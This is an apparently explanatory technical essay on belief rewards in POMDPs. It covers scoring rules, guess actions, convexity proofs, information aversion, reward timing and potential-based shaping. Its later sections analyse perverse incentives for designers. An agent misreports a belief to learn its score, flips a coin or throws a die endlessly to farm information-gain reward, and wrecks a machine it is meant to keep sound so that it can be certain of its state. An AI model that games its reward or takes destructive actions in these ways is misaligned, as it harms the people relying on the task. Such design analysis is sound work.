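The choice of score also determines how much different later decisions count. Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem by Schervish under which a proper score for two states is a weighted mixture of choices between two options, each with its own threshold probability for switching. The squared-error score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold q a weight proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. A designer who picks negative entropy therefore puts most weight on decisions that need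 near-certainty, whether or not the designer intends to.

### The guess must not change the state, and the score must stay hidden

The equivalence fails if the guess affects what the agent is guessing about. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij trace the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect its outcome to McCarthy's 1956 paper, and give an example where no correct forecast exists, in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds one half. Distancing prevents the cases, and without it there are many, so every forecast is wrong. A forecast of cases under each policy can be correct, but Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual proper scores don't reliably reward correct forecasts in such settings.

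Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem can arise with any strictly proper score. There are cases where only one forecast would be accurate once published, yet the forecaster does better with another. In their simulations with a squared-error score, errors above 5 to 10% were common. They also describe a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each turn out to be accurate. With the logarithmic score, the forecaster expects −0.97 bits at 0.6 and −0.47 at either of the others, so it prefers forecasting 0.9 to 0.6 even though this makes a bank run more likely.

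The agent must also not see its score while it still has decisions to make. If it guesses "sound" and earns 1, it knows the state. The logarithmic score can also give it a reason to misreport its belief. At a belief of 0.5, an honest report earns −1 in either state, so the score reveals nothing. A report of 0.51 earns −0.97 if the machine is sound and −1.03 if it is faulty, so the score reveals the state. This dishonest report lowers the average score by only about 0.0003 bits, and if the machine doesn't change, the agent's next report can earn 0.

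A POMDP meets this condition by default, because the agent updates its belief using observations and not rewards. The score gives the agent information only if the designer includes it among the observations.

### Guess actions in planning

In *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020) compare the ρPOMDP to Spaan and colleagues' POMDP with information rewards (POMDP-IR). Every action in a POMDP-IR combines a normal action, such as turning on a camera, with a guess about the state. The guess earns a reward but doesn't affect states or observations. In the simplest version there is one possible guess per state, worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The designer of a ρPOMDP starts with a curve, such as negative entropy, and approximates it with lines, while the designer of a POMDP-IR starts with the questions users will ask,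 such as how many people are in a room.

When the belief reward is the highest of a finite set of lines, the two models are equivalent. Each line corresponds to a guess whose score in each state is the line's height there, so either model can be converted into the other. An earlier report, Satsangi, Whiteson and Spaan's *An Analysis of Piecewise-Linear and Convex Value Functions for Active Perception POMDPs*, proves this by induction on the number of steps left. At every belief b, the best guess has an expected score of ρ(b), and guessing changes neither the probabilities of the observations nor the beliefs that follow them. So if the two models give the same total with t − 1 steps left, they also do with t. The proof assumes that the agent always makes the guess with the highest expected score.

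Combining 10 camera settings with 100 guesses makes 1,000 possible actions, but the planner doesn't have to compare them all if the agent is rewarded only for its guesses. In that case, the guess affects only the current reward, and the camera setting affects only what comes later. Satsangi and colleagues therefore have the planner choose them separately, so it compares 10 settings and then 100 guesses.

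The construction also works for a team whose reward depends on its members' combined observations. In *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020), choosing a guess again means choosing one tangent plane. But choosing the right plane requires the belief based on everyone's observations, which a member that knows only its own may not have.

### Exact for straight pieces, approximate for entropy

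Most POMDP planners store the value function as a list of planes, and the value of a belief is the height of the highest plane at that belief. A piecewise linear convex reward, one made of finitely many flat pieces, fits this format exactly. It gives the planner more planes to combine at each step but adds no error. Negative entropy is curved everywhere, so representing the reward alone exactly would take infinitely many planes.

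The usual remedy is to keep a finite number of touching lines, which for the logarithmic score means limiting the probabilities the agent may report. Satsangi and colleagues use lines that touch at 0.3 and 0.7. The agent earns log₂ 0.7 = −0.51 bits for leaning the right way and log₂ 0.3 = −1.74 bits for leaning the wrong way. Its expected score is 0.13 bits below negative entropy at b = 0.5 and 0.51 bits below at certainty. The largest error falls to 0.15 bits with nine permitted reports (0.1 to 0.9) and to about 0.015 bits with 99 (0.01 to 0.99). In all three cases, the error is largest at certainty.

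Araya-López and colleagues proved a general bound. Let δ be the greatest distance from any belief to the nearest point where a line touches. The error in the reward is at most Cδ^α, and with exact planning the error in the total discounted reward is at most

Cδ^α / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, the bound on the total is 20 times the bound on a single reward. The constants C and α depend on the reward. Standard proofs of this kind assume a limit on the curve's slope, which negative entropy doesn't have, because its slope becomes infinite at certainty. Araya-López and colleagues assume the weaker Hölder condition: the reward changes by at most a constant times the distance between two beliefs raised to a power α, with α greater than 0 and no more than 1. Negative entropy satisfies this. The bound guarantees that the error vanishes as the designer adds lines, but because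 it leaves C unspecified, it doesn't say how many lines are enough.

A small error in the reward can also remove an incentive completely. If the earlier agent, with a belief of 0.8 and a 70% sensor, can report only 0.3 or 0.7, it reports 0.7 after either reading. The reading is therefore worth nothing to it, as under the V-shaped reward.

The cruder 0–1 guess approximates negative entropy less well as the number of states n grows. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) shifts the guess's expected score by a constant so that it touches negative entropy from below, and shows that the gap is then at most −1 + log(e + n − 1) nats. This bound is 0.31 nats for two states, where entropy ranges from 0 to 0.69, and 1.27 for eight, where it ranges from 0 to 2.08. Raising the reward for a right guess from 1 to 2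 cuts the largest gap for eight states to 0.97. An agent rewarded only for guessing the right room out of eight will still see no value in ruling out a room it would never have guessed, provided its best guess stays the same.

### Concave rewards and an opponent

A concave curve is the lowest of its touching lines, so

ρ(b) = min over m of Σ b(s) r(s, m)

Here a rival chooses m to make the agent's expected reward as low as possible. Suppose the rival bets on whether the machine is sound, and the agent loses 1 if the rival is right. If the rival knows everything the agent knows, the agent expects −b or −(1 − b), whichever is lower. Plotted against b, this reward is an upside-down V, so it is concave. If the rival instead reports a probability and the agent receives the rival's logarithmic score with the sign reversed, the agent's expected reward is the entropy of its belief.

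The opponent needs to know only what the agent believes. The table gives the agent's expected reward in the betting example, starting from b = 0.5.

| What the rival knows when it bets | Agent doesn't read the sensor | Agent reads the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| everything the agent knows | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| only the starting belief | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| the machine's true state | −1 | −1 |

Only the first row gives the agent a reason not to look. In the other rows, the agent's readings don't help the opponent, either because the opponent can't see the agent's records or because the opponent can see the machine itself.

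Some real situations fit the first row. A company may decide not to commission a safety study that a court could later force it to hand over. A buyer may prefer not to survey a house if the seller will read the survey before naming a price. An agent whose logs an attacker can copy has a similar reason to leave some things unmeasured. In these cases the designer can derive the concave reward from the opponent's options and replace it if those options change. For instance, better security would move the agent to the second row and remove its reason to avoid measuring.

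For anxiety, the opponent is only a way of writing the formula. Any continuous concave curve is, at each point, the lowest of some set of lines, so being able to write a frightened patient's reward with an opponent is no evidence that the patient is guarding against anyone. The opponent reading can be quite artificial, as with Lipnowski and Mathevet's penalty for changing one's mind. Its two lines are b′ − b and b − b′, where b is the old belief and b′ the new one, so the "opponent" would have to wait to see which way the belief moves and then impose a penalty equal to the distance. Offering a sealed result that nobody else could ever obtain would separate the two cases, because the buyer would accept it and the patient would still refuse.

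Robust statistics also has an adversary, but this one chooses the probabilities instead of responding to them. *Dual Scoring* describes a result by Grünwald and Dawid about an agent that knows only that the true probabilities lie in some set and prepares for the worst of them. With a proper score, this agent behaves as if it were minimizing a strictly convex function over the set. With the logarithmic score, it reports the highest-entropy belief in the set. The agent is cautious about which belief to hold, but this caution gives it no reason to avoid an observation.

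### Do convex belief rewards add anything?

Since every convex reward is the best score available from some set of guesses, a convex belief reward adds no expressive power to ordinary state rewards once guess actions are allowed. This holds even for the hidden-object example that Araya-López and colleagues used to argue for belief rewards. If the agent can name a location as well as search, then after searching every place but one it can name the last one and earn the full score. The same approach works for surveillance without a final answer, because the agent can guess at every step. The advantage of belief rewards is therefore convenience, as the designer can write down one curve instead of a long or infinite list of guesses.

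The argument covers only convex rewards, because the agent chooses the best available guess, and the result is convex however many guesses the designer adds. A concave reward needs a second player, an opponent. A reward that is convex in some places and concave in others may need both a guess and an opponent. For example, the S-shaped reward 3b² − 2b³ is the sum of a convex part, 3b², which a guess can earn, and a concave part, −2b³, which an opponent can impose. Even together, a guess and an opponent can't produce the reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at b = 0.9, because convex and concave curves can jump only at certainty (b = 0 or 1).

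A planner with a model of the world can calculate the expected score of a guess from its belief, but a system that learns from experience needs someone to supply the true state to score its guesses. Satsangi and colleagues assume that a set of observations labelled with the right answers is available for training, so their agent never has to calculate a belief.

The equivalence also assumes that the agent's beliefs are accurate. A belief reward depends only on how confident the agent is, but the score for a guess also depends on the outcome, so the two have the same average only if the agent's probabilities are right. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that each machine it looks after is sound, when in fact half of them are faulty. With negative entropy as its reward, it receives −0.08 bits per machine, close to the maximum of zero. With the logarithmic score, it receives an average of −3.33 bits.

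## Decisions over many steps: useful information and the timing of the reward

An agent that can act on what it learns has a reason to seek information even if the reward it expects from each action is linear in its belief. Suppose the agent earns 1 for overhauling a faulty machine or leaving a sound one alone, and 0 otherwise. It expects b if it leaves the machine alone and 1 − b if it overhauls it. Both are linear, so a reading would be worth nothing to an agent that had already committed to one action. An agent that decides after the reading has the same V-shaped reward as the agent that guessed "sound" or "faulty". Starting from a belief of 0.5, it expects 0.5 without a reading and 0.9 with one.

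This V is the value function for a single decision. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses the convexity of such functions to show that information never has negative value for a Bayesian agent with an ordinary reward. Over many steps, the agent chooses among whole plans ("read the sensor, overhaul if it reads faulty, otherwise run the machine and read again"). With a state reward, each plan's expected total reward is still linear in the starting belief, so the value function, which takes the highest of these totals at each belief, is convex.

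### How convexity passes from one step to the next

With a belief reward, the plans no longer have straight lines, so the argument has to go step by step. Let Vₙ(b) be the best total the agent can expect with n steps left. Then

Vₙ(b) = max over a of [ρ(b, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | a, b) Vₙ₋₁(bₐₒ)]

where bₐₒ is the belief after action a and observation o, and the sum runs over the observations. Theorem 3.1 of Araya-López and colleagues states that if ρ is convex in the belief for every action, every Vₙ is convex too. The proof is by induction. With no steps left the value is zero, which is convex, so it remains to show that if Vₙ₋₁ is convex, Vₙ is as well.

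The difficult term is Vₙ₋₁(bₐₒ), because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation and the later belief is therefore not a linear function of the earlier one. But the formula also multiplies by that probability, and this repairs the damage. Take starting beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8, and the belief halfway between them, 0.5. The sensor reads "sound" with probability 0.26, 0.74 and 0.5 respectively, and moves the three beliefs to 0.69, 0.97 and 0.9. The last of these is a weighted average of the other two, with weights 0.26 and 0.74:

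0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.97 = 0.9

Since Vₙ₋₁ is convex, Vₙ₋₁(0.9) is at most 0.26 Vₙ₋₁(0.69) + 0.74 Vₙ₋₁(0.97). Multiplying both sides by 0.5, the probability of "sound" at the halfway belief, turns the left side into the "sound" term at 0.5 and the right side into the average of the "sound" terms at 0.2 and 0.8. The term therefore passes the test for convexity, and the same calculation works for any observation and any two starting beliefs.

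A sum of convex functions is convex, so summing over the observations and then adding ρ(b, a) gives a convex function for each action. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, so taking the best action gives a convex Vₙ.

By Jensen's inequality, an agent with a convex Vₙ never loses on average from receiving free information with n steps left. But reading the sensor isn't always the best choice, because it may use up a step that the agent could have spent on something else.

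Now let ρ be concave. The argument about observations works with the inequality reversed, and sums of concave functions are concave. The last step of the proof fails because the maximum of several concave functions need not be concave. For example, the lines b and 1 − b are both concave, but their maximum is V-shaped. The value function stays concave if the agent has only one plan available, but when it can choose among plans, the value function can be concave, convex or neither, so the concavity of ρ does not determine whether the agent wants to look.

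### Disliking information and still wanting it

Lipnowski and Mathevet build a classification on this difference. They call an agent *psychologically* information-averse if it dislikes information when its action is fixed, and *behaviorally* information-averse if it dislikes information even when it can respond. Each kind of aversion has a matching kind of love and of indifference. Let u(a, b) be the agent's reward from action a at belief b, and let U(b) be the reward from the best action. Their Theorem 1 has four parts:

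- The agent is psychologically information-loving, averse or neutral exactly when u(a, b) is convex, concave or linear in b for every action.
- It is behaviorally information-loving, averse or neutral exactly when U is convex, concave or linear.
- A psychologically information-loving agent is also behaviorally information-loving.
- If u is concave in the action and the belief together, and the actions form a convex set, the agent is behaviorally information-averse.

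Psychological aversion to information does not always imply behavioral aversion. Lipnowski and Mathevet give the example of a job candidate who could find out, five minutes before a talk, whether the slides contain embarrassing typos. The candidate may prefer not to know if there is no laptop at hand, because bad news would be distracting during the talk. But a candidate who has a laptop wants to know, because there is time to fix the slides.

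In their worked example, an agent estimates a state θ, which is 0 or 1. The agent believes that θ = 1 with probability ν. It chooses an estimate a between 0 and 1, loses the squared error (θ − a)², and receives k times the variance of its belief, V(ν) = ν(1 − ν). (V is not a value function here.) When k is positive, the variance term rewards the agent for being unsure.

Hold the estimate fixed. The expected squared error is then linear in ν, so all the curvature comes from kV(ν), whose second derivative is −2k. The agent is therefore psychologically information-averse for any positive k. If it can choose its estimate, it does best to report its belief, a = ν, as with the squared-error score, and its expected loss is then the variance. Its reward is then

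U(ν) = kV(ν) − V(ν) = (k − 1)V(ν)

For k between 0 and 1, the coefficient is negative, so U is convex and the agent wants all the information it can get. At k = 1 the agent is indifferent to information, and above 1 it prefers to get none.

With k = 0.5, a starting belief of 0.5 and a sensor that is right 90% of the time, a reading lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.09. If the agent must keep its estimate at 0.5, the reading reduces its enjoyment by 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 and brings no benefit. If it can revise its estimate, the reading also reduces its squared error by 0.16, leaving it 0.08 better off overall.

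The same example shows what the fourth part of the theorem requires. The reward is kν(1 − ν) − ν + 2aν − a², and its second derivatives show that it is concave in a and ν together exactly when k is at least 1. In that case, suppose the agent would choose one estimate at one belief and a different estimate at another. At the belief halfway between them, it can choose the estimate halfway between them and get at least the average of the two rewards, so it gains nothing by finding out more. An agent that must either overhaul a machine or leave it alone has no such middle option, so the fourth part can't apply to it.

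Lipnowski and Mathevet also show that when an agent dislikes information but needs it, an adviser with the agent's interests at heart can do no better than recommend an action without explaining the evidence. Suppose a technician takes three independent readings from the machine's sensor and recommends whatever the majority suggests. The recommendation is right with probability 0.972. Hearing all three readings would not change any repair decision, but it would lower the agent's expected entropy from 0.184 bits to 0.138. An agent that values its uncertainty therefore keeps more of it by hearing only the recommendation, without losing any repair income. An information-loving agent would rather see the readings.

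### How large a bonus for uncertainty stops the agent from looking

Return to the repair decision that pays 1 if it is right, and add a bonus of λ for each bit of entropy the agent has left when it decides. From 0.5, a free reading raises the expected payment for the repair by 0.4 and lowers the entropy by 0.531 bits. The agent looks if

0.4 > 0.531λ, that is, if λ < 0.753

A concave term in the reward therefore makes an agent avoid information only if the term outweighs the information's usefulness. That usefulness depends on what the agent already believes.

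| Starting belief in "sound" | Gain in expected repair payment | Entropy lost (bits) | Agent looks if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.531 | 0.753 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.456 | 0.439 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.358 | 0.280 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.211 | 0 |

When the agent's belief is 0.9, even a reading of "faulty" lowers it only to 0.5, where leaving the machine alone is still as good as overhauling it. The reading therefore has no instrumental value, and even the smallest bonus for uncertainty makes the agent decline it.

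That last row assumes that only one reading is available. If the agent at 0.9 has two left, it can stop after "sound" and take the other reading after "faulty". This plan raises the expected repair payment from 0.9 to 0.972 and lowers the expected entropy by 0.307 bits, so the agent takes the first reading if λ is below about 0.235. An agent that judged each reading on its own would wrongly refuse it. Information measures do not show this pattern. Starting from 0.5, successive readings lower the expected entropy by 0.531, 0.211 and 0.120 bits, but they raise the expected repair payment by 0.4, 0 and 0.072.

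A moderate bonus can also make the agent prefer a less accurate sensor. With λ = 0.5, the agent's reward is the larger of b and 1 − b, plus half the entropy. This reward is 1 at certainty, rises to 1.161 at beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8, and falls back to 1 at 0.5. Starting from 0.5, the agent expects 1 with no information, 1.134 with the 90% sensor and 1 with a perfect test. An 80% sensor would give it 1.161, the value of the concave envelope at 0.5, so no observation could do better. Someone who offered this agent only the 90% sensor would see it use the sensor and might conclude that it seeks information.

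### When one agent values information more than another

The agent with λ = 0.2 gains more from every reading in the table than the agent with λ = 0.5. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives the general condition for agents that choose their actions. One agent values every observation at least as much as another, from every starting belief, exactly when the first agent's value function minus the second's is convex. Here the difference is −0.3H(b), which is convex, so the ranking holds for every possible sensor.

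The condition is the same as for belief rewards with no action, except that value functions replace rewards. Whitmeyer calls this theorem a modest contribution, and *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* traces one form of the equivalence to 1984. Whitmeyer's paper also covers agents that pay for information, at a cost that rises as the information spreads their beliefs further. If the difference is convex, such an agent always has a best choice that is not strictly less informative than the information it would have bought before.

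The condition is mainly useful for predicting how a change in an agent's options affects how much it values information. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor can put a cast on an injured hand or do nothing. The hand may have a sprain, a simple break or a displaced break. If an insurer starts to cover surgery, which is best only when a displaced break is very likely, the value of information rises or stays the same. If the insurer instead starts to cover stretching exercises, a cautious choice that is tolerable in most cases, some information loses its value. A doctor undecided between a cast and nothing would have found any clue useful, but will now prescribe the exercises unless the clue is strong.

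In the machine example, suppose the agent can also give the machine a light service, which pays 0.6 in either state. A sensor that is right 55% of the time was worth 0.05 to an agent with belief 0.5, but it is now worth nothing because the agent will choose the service after either reading. Suppose instead that the agent can scrap the machine for parts, which pays 1.5 if it is faulty and −3 if it is sound. Scrapping is best only for beliefs below 1/7, where the agent would otherwise have overhauled the machine. This option adds a convex, hockey-stick-shaped term to the value function, and the 90% sensor's value at 0.5 rises from 0.4 to 0.475. Whitmeyer proves that adding a single action makes information more valuable if and only if the new action replaces just one old action across the beliefs where it is best.

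Taking actions away never makes information more valuable in this sense, unless the removed actions, or all the remaining ones, were never worth choosing. So a designer can't make an agent generally more curious by narrowing its useful options. Giving the agent an additional, separate decision about the same state, whose payoff is added to the old one, always makes information more valuable. According to *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, every increase of this kind is equivalent to adding such a decision.

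Lipnowski and Mathevet find that when there are two states, an agent that values every observation less chooses less informative ones. With more states this can fail, because an agent that becomes more averse to information may give up one kind and take more of another.

### Paying for certainty at each step, at the end, or as it changes

So far the agent has received its belief reward once. In a longer task the designer also has to decide when to give it. Let c(b) be a measure of certainty, such as negative entropy, and let b₀, b₁, …, b_T be the agent's beliefs over T steps. The designer could reward the agent with c(b) after every step, with c(b) only at the end, or with the change in c(b) after every step.

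Without discounting, the last two come to the same thing. Over three steps, the changes add up to

[c(b₁) − c(b₀)] + [c(b₂) − c(b₁)] + [c(b₃) − c(b₂)] = c(b₃) − c(b₀)

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians say that such a sum *telescopes*. The agent can't affect c(b₀), so in both cases it tries to be as certain as possible at the end.

If the agent is rewarded at every step for its level of certainty, how early it becomes certain affects its choices. Suppose a task has five steps and the agent starts with a belief of 0.5. It can choose a rough test that is right 70% of the time and gives its result before the first reward, or a careful test that is right 90% of the time and gives its result just before the last. The rough test removes 0.119 bits of entropy and the careful one 0.531. If the agent is rewarded only at the end, or for changes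 in certainty, it picks the careful test. If it is rewarded for its level of certainty at every step, it picks the rough test, which earns 0.119 five times for a total of 0.594, while the careful test earns 0.531 once.

An agent that likes uncertainty does the opposite. If the entropy bonus arrives at each of five steps and the repair decision comes last, the agent gives up 5 × 0.531 bits by taking an early reading, so it takes one only if λ is below 0.15. If it takes the reading just before the last bonus, it gives up 0.531 bits only once, and the threshold is 0.753 again. For λ between 0.15 and 0.753, the agent therefore waits until just before the last bonus to take the reading.

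Rewarding negative entropy at every step can also make an agent quit early if it can end the task when it likes. Negative entropy is never above zero, so each additional step lowers the agent's total reward unless the agent is certain. An agent with a belief of 0.5 expects −0.469 if it stays for one free reading and then quits, and gets 0 if it quits immediately. It therefore quits without looking, even though its reward is convex. If the designer adds 1 bit to the reward at every step, the reward is never negative and the agent has a reason to stay as long as it can. This constant makes no difference to a single observation, and it cancels if the designer rewards changes in negative entropy instead.

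Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, prove that rewarding information gain at each step is equivalent to rewarding the total gain at the end, even when the agent decides when to stop. They measure information by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let b₀ be the starting belief, b₁ and b₂ the beliefs after one and two observations, and D(b₂, b₀) the divergence of b₂ from b₀. Splitting the logarithm in D(b₂, b₀) gives D(b₂, b₁) plus a term that is linear in b₂. Before the second observation, the expected value of b₂ is b₁ by the average-belief rule, so the expected value of the linear term is D(b₁, b₀). The expected total gain is therefore the sum of the expected gains at each step.

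This equality holds only on average, whereas changes in entropy telescope in every run. If the agent reads "sound" and then "faulty", its belief goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back. Its changes in entropy cancel, but its divergences are 0.531 and 0.737 bits, which total 1.268 even though its belief ends where it started. A Bayesian agent can't increase its expected reward this way, because in runs where the readings agree, the divergences add up to correspondingly less than the divergence of the final belief from the initial one. An agent whose beliefs swing back and forth more than Bayes' rule allows would gain reward from the swings.

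Designers of current systems use the telescoping property too. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) models an agent that looks up documents while it works out an answer. A reward for the final answer comes late and gives little information about which searches helped, so the paper also rewards reductions in uncertainty along the way. It justifies this on the grounds that the gains add up over steps and are not negative. The gains add up however the agent updates its beliefs, because this is only arithmetic. They are guaranteed not to be negative only on average and only under Bayesian updating, so if a system's stated uncertainty changes in some other way, its average gain may be negative.

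### What discounting does to payments for change

With a discount factor γ below 1, the changes no longer cancel exactly. If the designer pays c(b₁) − c(b₀), then c(b₂) − c(b₁), and so on, the discounted total over an endless task is

−c(b₀) + (1 − γ) [c(b₁) + γc(b₂) + γ²c(b₃) + …]

The discounted sum adds each level of certainty at one step and subtracts it at the next, when the discount makes it slightly smaller. The net effect is to reward the agent at every step with 1 − γ times the level. With γ = 0.95, a reward that the designer intends for progress therefore gives the agent 5% of the level of certainty at each step.

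To make the terms cancel, the designer has to discount the later level within each payment, and pay γc(b′) − c(b) for a move from b to b′. After T steps the discounted total is

γᵀc(b_T) − c(b₀)

If c is bounded, as negative entropy is with finitely many states, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. In the limit, the designer's rewards add −c(b₀) to the total of every plan, so they don't change the ranking of plans or the agent's best behavior.

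| Payment for moving from b to b′ | What the agent has a reason to seek |
|---|---|
| c(b′) − c(b), no discount, fixed end | certainty at the end |
| c(b′) − c(b), discounted, endless task | certainty at every step, weighted by 1 − γ |
| γc(b′) − c(b), discounted, endless task | nothing beyond the original reward |

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, has long used added rewards of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is called a *potential* and usually depends on the state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Ng and colleagues (1999) with proving that adding these rewards doesn't change the best policy if the task never ends or ends in a state the agent can't leave. The linear terms that *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* adds to a belief reward cancel in the same way.

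A deadline restores some of the incentive. With γ = 0.95, the leftover factor γᵀ is 0.006 after 100 steps but 0.60 after 10, so in a short task the agent still receives more than half of the reward for final certainty. The standard remedy, given in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to set the potential to zero when an episode ends, which cancels all the reward the agent received for becoming certain. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object that this remedy makes little sense for a potential that measures knowledge, because what an agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next.

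Lidayan and colleagues extend the theorem to potentials that depend on everything the agent has observed, including rewards. They prove that an added reward preserves optimal learning in every task if and only if it has the form γφ′ − φ. They note that information gain, measured as the fall in entropy, has this form when γ = 1. With any other γ, the plain fall in entropy (the second row of the table) can change what the agent does.

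They also prove a result for ordinary training, where an agent improves its behavior from episode to episode. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, the payments eventually stop mattering, because the total rise still to come must shrink below any amount one cares to name. The number of different levers an agent has tried is such a potential. Lidayan and colleagues list information gain as another example, but certainty can fall after a single observation, as it does when the agent at 0.8 reads "faulty". The highest certainty reached so far would meet the condition. (Their experiments with trained agents fit the theory.)

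A payment that leaves the best behavior unchanged can still help a planner or learner find that behavior. In *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) computed plans for a simulated insect that tracks a smell to its source, and added such a payment using a potential based on the distance to the source. They could not get comparable results without it on a grid with thousands of points, but on grids of about a hundred points it was unnecessary and even counterproductive.

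### Earning information gain from a coin

All these sums assume that each change starts from the belief the agent held after the previous step, but many definitions of information gain start from a different belief. In a changing world, the agent first predicts how its action will affect the state, then updates this *predicted belief* with an observation. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* defines the gain as the expected fall in uncertainty from the predicted belief to the updated one. This isolates the sensor's contribution but leaves out any uncertainty the action created.

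An agent sees a coin lying on a table and knows that it shows heads, so the entropy of its belief is zero. If it flips the coin, its predicted belief gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. When it looks, the entropy returns to zero. An agent rewarded for the drop in entropy from the predicted belief therefore receives 1 bit per flip, and it can repeat this forever. After 100 flips it has received 100 bits but knows exactly as much about the coin as it did at the start. Flipping the coin would be no better than leaving it alone if the reward were the agent's level of certainty after each look, or the undiscounted change in that certainty from one look to the next.

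In the general formula without discounting, the total gain measured from predicted beliefs equals the fall in entropy from the start of the task to the end, plus all the entropy that the agent's actions and the world added along the way. The agent is rewarded for removing this added entropy, so it has a reason to create some.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the same problem "camping on a toy" and describes it with a fair die, which yields ln 6 nats, or about 2.58 bits, on every throw. The machine's sensor gives only 0.531 bits on the first reading and less on later ones, so an agent that maximizes this kind of gain would ignore the machine and throw the die.

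Rewarding information gain is often used to fix a different weakness. An agent rewarded for prediction errors will stare at random noise, which it can never predict. Belikov notes that such noise brings large errors but little information gain, because seeing it tells the agent nothing about the state. This remedy fails for the die because its upper face is part of the state, so each throw gives the agent something new to learn. If the reward covered only a fixed unknown, such as whether the die is loaded, the agent's expected total gain could never exceed its initial uncertainty about it, and the agent would eventually have no reason to throw again. The unknowns in Cheng and Huan's experiments are fixed in this way, so an agent can't collect the step-by-step rewards without limit.

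### A risky move that looks as good as a safe one

Measuring gain from the predicted belief can also make an agent careless. In an example from *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, a mobile robot has n bits of uncertainty about its position. A fast, risky movement would raise this to n + m bits, and a slow, safe one to n + h bits, where h is smaller than m. After either movement, its sensor removes k bits, so the gain from the predicted belief is the same. But the robot ends up with n + m − k bits of uncertainty after the risky movement and n + h − k after the safe one, so a reward for the level of certainty favors the safe movement.

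The paper gives the information gains as m − k and h − k and concludes that a robot maximizing information gain would prefer the risky movement. But by the paper's own definition, the gain is k in both cases, since the sensor removes k bits either way. The robot would therefore be indifferent between the two movements, which is still a problem because the measure doesn't account for the risk at all.

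The stronger conclusion holds for many real sensors, which remove more uncertainty when there is more to remove. Suppose an agent knows its machine is sound and must run it either hard or gently before taking a reading with the 90% sensor. Running the machine hard lowers the predicted belief that it is sound to 0.5, and running it gently lowers that belief to 0.9.

| | Run hard | Run gently |
|---|---|---|
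| Entropy before the reading (bits) | 1 | 0.469 |
| Expected entropy after the reading | 0.469 | 0.258 |
| Gain from the predicted belief | 0.531 | 0.211 |
| Change from the original belief | −0.469 | −0.258 |

An agent runs the machine hard if it is rewarded for gain from the predicted belief, but gently if it is rewarded for its level of certainty or for the change from the belief it held before acting. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* combines a reward for the level of certainty with an ordinary state reward. Rewarding the level of certainty removes the incentive to create uncertainty, though an agent can also raise that level by making the world more predictable.

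## Becoming certain without observing: changing the world or changing the belief

The average-belief rule applies only to observations. An action that changes the world can move the agent's belief to any value, and the possible changes in belief no longer have to average to zero.

Suppose the agent looking after the machine can also wreck it. The agent earns 1 if the machine is sound, plus w times the negative entropy of its belief. It starts with a belief of 0.5 that the machine is sound and can take one action before it receives the reward.

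| Action | Expected state reward | Entropy left (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 − w |
| Read the sensor | 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.5 − 0.469w |
| Wreck the machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any positive w, the agent prefers reading to doing nothing. It prefers wrecking to reading when 0.469w exceeds 0.5, that is, when w is above about 1.07. The agent then destroys a machine that it would prefer to be sound, because wrecking the machine is the only way it can be certain of the machine's condition.

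A poor sensor makes this worse. If the sensor is right only 70% of the time, a reading leaves 0.881 bits of entropy and the threshold falls to 0.57. Two readings from the 90% sensor raise the threshold to 1.94, and a perfect sensor removes it.

The agent might also read the sensor first and then decide whether to wreck the machine. With w = 1, if the sensor reads "sound", the machine is worth 0.9 − 0.469 = 0.431, so the agent keeps it. If the sensor reads "faulty", the machine is worth 0.1 − 0.469 = −0.369, so the agent wrecks it, although one in ten machines with this reading is sound. If w is above 1.92, the agent would wreck the machine after either reading, so it has no use for the sensor.

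An overhaul that always works would be better than any of these options, since it makes the machine both sound and predictable. If the overhaul works only nine times in ten, wrecking the machine is better once w exceeds 1.92. A convex reward is always highest at some certainty, because the reward at any belief is at most the average of the rewards at the certainties it mixes. Negative entropy is equally high at every certainty, so only the state reward makes the agent prefer a working machine to a wreck. A large enough w can outweigh the state reward whenever breaking the machine is more reliable than fixing it.

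One way to avoid this is to reward certainty about something the agent can't change, such as whether the machine was working when the agent arrived. Wrecking the machine leaves the agent's belief about that at 0.5 and may destroy the evidence it needs to become certain.

A concave reward favors the opposite kind of interference. Suppose the agent knows that the machine is sound and earns λ for each bit of entropy on top of the 1 for a sound machine. It can run the machine harder, which gives it any chance of breaking down that the agent likes. Setting the derivative of b + λH(b) to zero gives

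b / (1 − b) = 2^(1/λ)

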